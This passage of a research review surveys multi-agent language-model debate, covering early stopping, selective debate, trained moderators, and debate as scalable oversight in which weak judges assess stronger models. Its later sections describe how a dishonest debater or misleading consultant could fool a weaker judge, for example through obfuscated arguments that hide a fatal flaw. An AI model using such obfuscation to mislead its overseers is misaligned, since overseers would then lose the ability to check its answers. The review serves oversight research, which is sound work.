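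The GSM8K calibration looks much better, with average scores of 0.38 for wrong debates and 0.85 for right ones, but it is probably based on very few errors. On average, 40 questions would produce less than one wrong debate at 99% accuracy, and two or three at MMLU's accuracy. Testing whether agreement predicts correctness requires enough wrong debates, which may take hundreds of questions when the models are this accurate.

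Any record of the results should also keep the outcome labels separate. "No consensus" means the evidence favored the lower hypothesis, and Morandi suggests sending such questions to a stronger model or a person. "Capped" means only that the debate ran out of rounds. The system still returns a majority answer. If a log recorded every returned answer as agreed, nearly all the MMLU questions would appear to have been settled by debate, even though the test could not settle them.

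A vote can stop early too. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling a single model, and achieved accuracy comparable to self-consistency with far fewer tokens. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used a rule based on the model's confidence, which reduced the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of the full vote. A debate that stops early should be compared with a vote that also stops early, because comparing it with a fixed vote of 16 would make the debate look more efficient than it is.

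### Agreement before and after the exchange

When three different models independently give the same number, their agreement is some evidence that the number is right. It is weaker evidence once they have read one another's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how quickly agreement loses its value as evidence. Seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then over three rounds of debate.

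After one exchange, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the exchange, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. A system that sent split verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none after it.

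These figures cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges disagreed more often on the excluded programs, so the results describe the easier part of the set. When Shu asked the judges to take a second look without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity still rose about four fifths as much as it did under debate, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to judges giving in to their peers. Any second pass can apparently remove disagreement, so a system that relies on disagreement should record it from the first answers.

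Peer messages have more effect when the debaters are copies of one model and the debate is longer. *Who Convinced Whom?* compared debate with a setup in which debaters revised their answers alone. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of initially divided teams were unanimous under debate, compared with about 36% without peer messages. By then, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised alone.

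Stopping at agreement can still save calls, because debaters who agree rarely change their answer afterward. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where debaters judged whether documents were relevant to a search, 96% of the 651 agreements reached in round 1 still held a round later. However, this stability is no extra reason to trust the answer.

### How many rounds to allow

A low fixed cap on the number of rounds is hard to improve on. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared full-length debates with a three-round cutoff and with two adaptive rules that use the debaters' answers to decide when to stop. Average accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5. The cutoff was about as accurate as the adaptive rules and used fewer tokens. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that nearly all the gain comes from the first exchange, so an adaptive rule has little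 left to save once that exchange is over.

Extra rounds can also do harm on the questions that seem to need them most. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, when a case was still ambiguous after two rounds, the debaters tended to drift toward a wrong consensus that the document was irrelevant. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two debaters stop when they agree, but also when they swap answers in one round and swap back in the next. If they are deadlocked in this way, the question goes to a larger group. Without the second stopping condition, they would use up every round the cap allowed.

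### Debating only some questions

Skipping a debate saves more than stopping it early. A selective system first produces an answer with little compute, then starts a debate only if some feature of that answer suggests that debate could help. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) ask one model for an answer, a critique of that answer and its confidence in each side. A small neural network then takes as input 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, readability and question type, along with the stated confidence. They trained the network on two datasets not used for testing. When the network's score falls below a threshold, the system runs Liang and colleagues' debate.

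*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes LASE, a method that uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer to decide whether to start a debate. If the probability of the least likely token is below a threshold, or the model's uncertainty over any token is too high, a critic criticizes the solution and the first model revises it. If the revision is still uncertain, a second helper offers hints, and then a third. The helpers are other instances of the same model, and only the first model gives answers. LASE needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

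Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then tokens per question. The vote uses five samples in the iMAD rows and seven in the LASE rows. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Test | One answer | Vote | Always debate | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMAD, MedQA | 76.6% / 653 | 77.3% / 3,482 | 81.9% / 4,034 | 82.0% / 1,300 |
| iMAD, MMLU | 86.8% / 764 | 88.2% / 3,772 | 89.5% / 3,348 | 89.2% / 1,010 |
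| iMAD, GSM8K | 71.3% / 618 | 74.5% / 3,622 | 76.4% / 3,446 | 84.8% / 1,025 |
| LASE, MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% / 700 | 86.4% / 5,200 | 74.8% / 11,800 | 87.2% / 1,100 |
| LASE, MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% / 1,000 | 73.8% / 7,300 | 73.8% / 16,100 | 74.2% / 1,800 |

Across its six test datasets, iMAD debated 4% to 22% of questions and used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question. Its accuracy was about the same as debating every question on MedQA and MMLU, and 8.4 points higher on GSM8K. On GSM8K, debating every question changed 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 14.0% from right to wrong. The debates triggered by iMAD's network corrected 16.2% of all answers and spoiled 2.7%.

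That result is impressive, but the starting accuracy is suspiciously low. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.3% on GSM8K here but 88.4% on reworded versions of the same kind of problem in the LASE experiments. Many of the first answers may have failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as the 512-token output limit, and surface features of the text could easily reveal those failures. The vote may also be a weak baseline, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because Fan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 by default.

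LASE's advantage over the vote is clearer in token use than in accuracy. It used less than a quarter as many tokens as the vote with either model, but its leads of 0.8 and 0.4 points on MATH-500 amount to four and two questions. In a comparison with nearly equal token budgets, five runs of LASE with Gemini, combined by a vote, scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, and seven plain samples scored 86.4% with 5,200. That difference of eight questions could be due to chance.

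Changing the probability threshold raised the share of questions that GPT-4.1-mini passed to helpers from 21% to 43%, while accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%. A threshold of this kind can't detect confident mistakes. Answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were still wrong 14.5% of the time.

### Safe to debate, but not always useful

Disagreement among a few samples is the simplest signal, because it needs neither training nor token probabilities. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested it with a limit of 960 generated tokens per question. A three-sample vote could use up to 320 tokens per sample, and a debate between two debaters and a moderator split the same total across seven calls. The table covers 300 MuSiQue questions, with supporting documents in the prompt. "Corrected" counts questions that the vote got wrong and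 the debate got right, and "spoiled" counts the reverse.

| Model | First three answers | Questions | Vote | Debate | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two to one | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | All the same | 98 | 74% | 70% | 5 | 8 |
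| Ministral 3 8B | Two to one | 109 | 52% | 45% | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | All different | 93 | 19% | 25% | 14 | 9 |

Debate beat voting only when all three answers differed. A rule that debated only those questions scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better of always voting and always debating. The confidence intervals for both gains include zero. The rule averaged about five calls per question, since it always draws three samples and makes seven more calls on a quarter to a third of questions.

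A perfect choice between vote and debate would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%, so most of the possible gain was out of reach. With Llama, 31 of the 47 helpful debates (66%) were on questions where at least two of the first answers agreed. (The study's abstract says the first answers were unanimous in all 31, but they were unanimous in only 17.) No rule based on the votes alone can separate these 31 questions from the ones where debate did harm.

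Starting a debate when the first answers disagree can improve accuracy overall and still overturn a large share of the right answers. When all three answers differ, the vote is usually wrong, so a debate has few right answers to overturn. Ministral's vote was right on about 18 of those 93 questions, and the debate overturned nine of those right answers. That is about half, compared with about one in nine when the votes were unanimous. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar danger in debates among copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. When the copies disagreed at first, the correct debater gave up its verdict under its peers' influence in 35% to 40% of cases. The MuSiQue study also didn't test whether spending the seven debate calls on more samples might have broken the three-way ties just as well.

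*Statistical Scouting* also asked Llama to give one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong and to decide whether to change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this. Because Llama changed every answer, its decisions couldn't be used to tell which questions needed a debate. iMAD also asks for a critique, but it uses a network to examine how the critique is written instead of accepting the model's verdict.

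Confidence was a somewhat better guide to when to debate in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which classifies how arguments relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Debate improved 54 of the least certain predictions and worsened 41, but 62% of its changes to the most certain predictions were for the worse. A confidence threshold cut the debates to 14% of cases.

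### Separating stopping from judging

A model that decides when to stop a debate often also picks the answer, so a gain could come from either job. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator to do both, then tested each separately. Two debaters discuss a question for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads their current responses and either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, continuing when neither did, and giving the right final answer.

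The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B in every role. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems, and the other four benchmarks use 500 questions each. The last column is the unweighted average of all five.

| When the debate stops | Who answers | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | One chain of thought | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 52.8 |
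| Standard debate | Vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| Standard debate | Untrained judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| Trained moderator decides | Vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 52.3 |
| Trained moderator decides | Untrained judge | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 54.1 |
| After three rounds | Trained moderator | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 |
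| Trained moderator decides | Trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 57.3 |

Trained stopping alone added an average of 0.3 points when a vote decided the answer and 1.3 when an untrained judge did. Trained judging after a fixed three rounds did no better than a vote. Trained stopping and trained judging together scored 57.3%, more than three points above any other combination, although trained stopping with an untrained judge did equally well on AMC. The two skills seem to depend on each other, probably because training rewarded the moderator's answers only at points where it chose to stop. A fixed number of rounds makes it answer in debates it would have continued.

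Training improved the moderator mostly by making it better at choosing among the answers the debaters proposed. Before training, it gave a wrong final answer on 77 MMLU questions for which a debater had proposed the right one, compared with 15 after training. Debaters proposed the right answer less often with the trained moderator, on 351 questions instead of 385, perhaps because it stopped the debate sooner.

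The moderator learned from GSM8K and MMLU training questions, so the other three benchmarks are a better test of whether its skill transfers. It beat a single chain of thought by 2.2 points on MATH-500, 4.6 points on StrategyQA and nine problems on AMC, but it used several rounds of debate against the baseline's one call. Hu, Wan and colleagues did not compare the debate with a vote over independent samples using the same number of calls, and they did not test the trained moderator at choosing among such samples without a debate.

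## Debate before a judge weaker than the debaters

The debates described so far used a judge as one way to get a better answer. Debate for oversight is evaluated by the accuracy of a judge weaker than the debaters, rather than by the debaters' own accuracy.

Comparing debate with the judge's unaided verdict shows whether the debate helped the judge. Comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed, shows whether adding an opponent was worth the extra calls. The formal guarantees for debate assume debaters trained on the judge's verdicts, but the experiments here only prompt models to play the roles.

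### A story the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding the source text from it. Each question was about a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and had two possible answers. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, in which a program marked every quotation that matched the story.

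| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When GPT-4 Turbo could read the story itself, it scored 92.5%. Debaters had 150 words per turn and the consultant had 300, so the judge read about the same amount under both methods. But debate used more model calls. Each argument was the most persuasive of 16 samples, so a debate needed 96 samples and a consultancy 48. Selecting for persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

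*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. The study used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro debating and four models judging. On tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the text helped more.

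On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence that the judge couldn't look up.

### Should a consultant have to defend a wrong answer?

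Debate beat consultancy in both studies, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Both studies made the consultant defend the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

(a + 1 − b)/2.

When the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. A judge who accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right (a) and 70% of the time when it is wrong (b) scores 60%. If the consultant instead chooses its answer and is right 88% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the hidden-text tasks, the same judge scores 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 30% = 82.8%. The difference of almost 23 points comes entirely from how the consultant gets its answer. Debate doesn't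 have this handicap, because the judge always hears a case for the right answer.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the consultant choose its side, training it to be as convincing as possible, and taking its choice as the answer. If true claims are easier to argue for, the consultant should learn to argue for them, even if it would otherwise mislead.

In one of Roger's toy models, this method beats debate. The convincingness of an argument is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is ε for the right answer and −ε for the wrong one. A debate judge who picks the more convincing argument is right with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This is only 55.6% if ε is a tenth of σ. A consultant that can't predict the random variation in convincingness does best by always arguing for the right answer, so its choice is always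 correct. The model assumes that seeing both arguments side by side doesn't help the judge, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

Khan objects to this assumption. A model can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one might accept it, but a judge who can compare them is more likely to see which is wrong. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, a consultant that wants to mislead the judge and can choose its side could mislead it on every question. Roger replies that this may well matter for very capable models, but that experiments have to show when.

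A researcher involved in the consultancy experiments defended the even split on different grounds in a reply to Roger's post. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a supervisor can score 90% by agreeing with everything, without supervising at all. Starting both methods at 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which a debater also chooses its side.

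The even split is reasonable for measuring whether a judge can detect a false argument, but it is a poor guide to whether a system that already gives its best answer should add an opponent. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for that decision.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy and open debate by selecting the transcripts in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer the model would have chosen itself. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with the open consultant than with the open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with the consultant. However, judges rejected the model's wrong answers much more often after a debate, though they also rejected more of its right answers.

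### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 study by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, uses open consultancy as its main baseline and lets both debaters choose their positions. A proposer writes a solution. A critic, another instance of the same model, reads it and declares whether it agrees. The two then write speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. By this description, a debate takes seven calls, and a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution in two speeches without a critic, takes four.

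The judge sees the full problem and the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems, scored by running tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

This kind of experiment depends on good tests. In an earlier pilot on another programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

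The study's measure is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

2h/(2h + f + m),

where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, f the number of times it gave it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 160/180 = 88.9% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 44.4%.

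In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of solutions that the judge or the critic got wrong.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
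| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 24 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 | 37 | 30 | 19 | 22 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 24 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions, with the rate of such approvals falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions that judges rejected hardly changed.

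The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on code. When the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, macro-F1 stayed about the same for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

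The table supports the claim that debate needs a critic better than the judge. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic made about as many as its judge.

To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had verified anything itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 91% of these debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the Qwen3 4B judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person checked a sample of these ratings, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

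In one example, the code had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, but it accepted sums that no tree can have. When the Qwen3.5 35B judge saw only the solution, it ran through the examples in the problem and approved the code. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a sum of at least 2n − 1. The judge then worked through a new three-node case, found that the code built a tree with the wrong sum, and rejected it.

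In the other transcript, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table listing a special case for 0 that the program didn't contain, and approved the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

Five pairings aren't enough to establish the condition, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Three pairings meet both requirements and the other two meet neither, so the data can't separate their effects. The two failures also involve less capable models, and two of the three successes are on ARC-AGI-2, which had no failures for comparison.

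A follow-up kept the debates with Qwen3.5 122B the same but varied the judge and its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, and the simpler prompt omitted those instructions. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
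| Qwen3.5 122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 |

The gain from debate shrinks because the judge gets better at assessing the solution without a critic, while the debate scores barely change. The gain in the last row could be due to chance. This fits the idea that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge. It also means a badly chosen judge prompt can double the apparent benefit of debate.

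In the three successful pairings, the judge's error rate after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so a user who trusted the critic could take its verdict and skip the judge. A separate judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test that. The published prompt for the code debates tells the proposer and critic that both can win, and that the critic loses if it objects to a solution the judge finds correct, so neither has any reason to defend a claim it believes is false.

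### One critique instead of a debate

Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, omitting the later speeches made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

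Removing the speeches reduces the budget from seven calls to three, one each for the solution, the critique and the verdict. The table shows tokens per question, in thousands, excluding those for the solution, which every method needs.

| Debaters | Consultancy | Full debate | Critique only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 38.0 | 60.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 89.9 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6 | 107.9 | 57.2 |

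A single critique used about half the tokens of the full debate, and 19% to 36% fewer than the consultancy it outperformed. It is the obvious version to try first in a system that needs one verdict per solution. The later speeches might still help train debaters, but the experiment didn't examine this.

### People who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people in five versions of an experiment. The questions were about technologies that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and 3D printing of organs. Each question paired a true statement with a plausible false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and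 the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

The headline result is a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question twice. They started below chance, partly because the study deliberately included similar numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the technologies. Their final score has a standard error of about five points, so it isn't clearly above 50%. It also isn't clearly above the 48.8% that 80 other people scored after a consultancy.

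After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the true statement, and only four of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the true statement and 18 of 41 switched away. The consultant had to defend the false statement half the time, so people who simply believed the consultant would show this pattern. Average confidence also rose after a consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

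Two other groups, totaling 232 people, judged a debate in the same way before discussing it with anyone. Combining them with the 92 gives a better estimate of the effect. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the earlier sixteen, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

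The results for model judges were mixed. The table compares these people with models that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

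Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. The larger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the answers, and they all remained far more accurate than the people. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore less general than it sounds. Gemma ended near chance, which suggests that it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. The other small Gemma model, tested by Kenton and colleagues, also judged worse after a debate when there was no hidden text for it to learn from.

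### Panels of judges

Several judges voting together might correct one judge's misreading of a debate. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of two correct groups after the debate. Three independent judges who were each right 58.6% of the time would have a correct majority 62.8% of the time, so the extra accuracy is about what we would expect from counting votes.

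Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked over the debate in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes. It went from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the debate with two models, each arguing for one statement, but that increase could be chance.

For the model panels, the researchers told some judges to hold a true general belief about the technology and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which isn't a significant change. When the copies had to discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and when consensus wasn't required, those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (25.8% vs. 17.7%).

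In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, discussion raised the average judge's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, such as different ages and backgrounds, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference.

The average judge can also improve just by adopting the majority's answer, which a vote would identify without discussion. Three rounds of discussion among seven judges take 21 calls on top of their seven individual verdicts. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with mixed panels, so it is unclear whether those 21 calls improved on a vote.

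## Recursive debate: depth and the judge's workload

In the experiments above, the judge reads every argument, which is impossible when the full case for an answer is too long to follow. Recursive debate narrows the dispute. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one they disagree about, and the first debater splits that one in turn. The judge checks only the last subclaim. The depth d counts the levels of splitting, unlike T, which counts repeated rounds on the same question.

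The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). They picture all the possible arguments about a question as a single tree of claims, objections and replies. The tree is too large to show anyone, but a debate follows one path through it. If both sides always make their best move, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

### A sum settled in ten halvings

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers below a huge limit, and a sum works the same way. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,210, when the true total is 51,200. She has to state a sum for each half, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After ten halvings, one number is left. Alice says it is 51, the judge looks it up and finds 41, and Bob wins.

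| Halvings | Numbers left | True sum | Alice's sum | Chance that checking one number finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,200 | 51,210 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 256 | 12,790 | 12,800 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 64 | 3,212 | 3,222 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 16 | 795 | 805 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 188 | 198 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 51 | 100% |

The last column assumes that only one number is wrong and the judge picks at random among the numbers left. The debate takes 21 debater calls (Alice's total, her ten splits and Bob's ten choices) and one judge call. It also requires checking ten additions, which a program can do. A million numbers would need only 20 levels.

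Alice must state both sums before Bob chooses. Otherwise she could give the true sum for whichever half he picked and leave the error in the other. The one experiment in the 2018 paper tested the effect of this kind of commitment. Two search algorithms argued over which digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during play.

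### When the depth cap comes too early

If the cap is six levels, the debate stops with 16 numbers in dispute. A judge who can add 16 numbers can settle the dispute, but one who can check only a single number will probably find nothing wrong and then have to guess. If the judge trusts Alice by default, a false total from her will win 15 times out of 16, while trusting Bob by default would let him defeat a true total just by disputing it.

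The depth cap therefore has to depend on how much the judge can check. With n numbers and a judge who can check w of them, halving takes log₂(n/w) levels. Wider splits need fewer levels but more checking at each one. For the 1,024 numbers, splitting into 32 parts instead of two at each level reduces the number of levels from ten to two, but increases the number of additions to check from ten to 62.

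Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who says that a capped debate can't settle the question and can justify that claim. Without a rule like this, the judge can't tell whether the debate has settled an answer or the answer is only a guess. To test the claim, the debater who made it tries to prolong the debate while the other tries to finish within the cap. If the other debater succeeds, the claim was false.

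A cap on the number of statements also limits what perfect players can settle. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited computing time can decide any problem in PSPACE if the number of statements may grow with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one statement, the judge is limited to NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. Each further statement moves the debate up one level in a hierarchy between NP and PSPACE.

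### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the debate about the sum because he can add up each half himself. The PSPACE theorem assumes that he can always find the wrong part, however much computation it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a moderate number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, which loses the main advantage of recursion.

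In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem with recursive debate when debaters have limited computation. They had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that isn't prime. A quick test proves this, but finding the factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, splits the range where its smaller factor must lie in half, and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If he guessed at each split, he would need about a thousand correct guesses in a row to reach the factor.

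The judge can't simply distrust Alice, because a dishonest Bob could also claim that a true argument contains a mistake he can't find. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to see through the factoring example, since testing whether a number is prime is plainly easier than factoring it. They found no such clue in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

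They also describe how a dishonest debater can obfuscate. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. The debater ends up either defending something true or holding enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when, if the argument were wrong, a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

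### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to locate the error. The current version is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the original claim is true. Each level then has four steps:

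1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol works out what they imply for the current claim and rewards Alice if she correctly predicted the direction of the change.
4. Alice chooses the subclaim to split next.

At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also earns an initial reward for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate, so she starts with less if she makes a claim that both know to be false.

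Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater knows which is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

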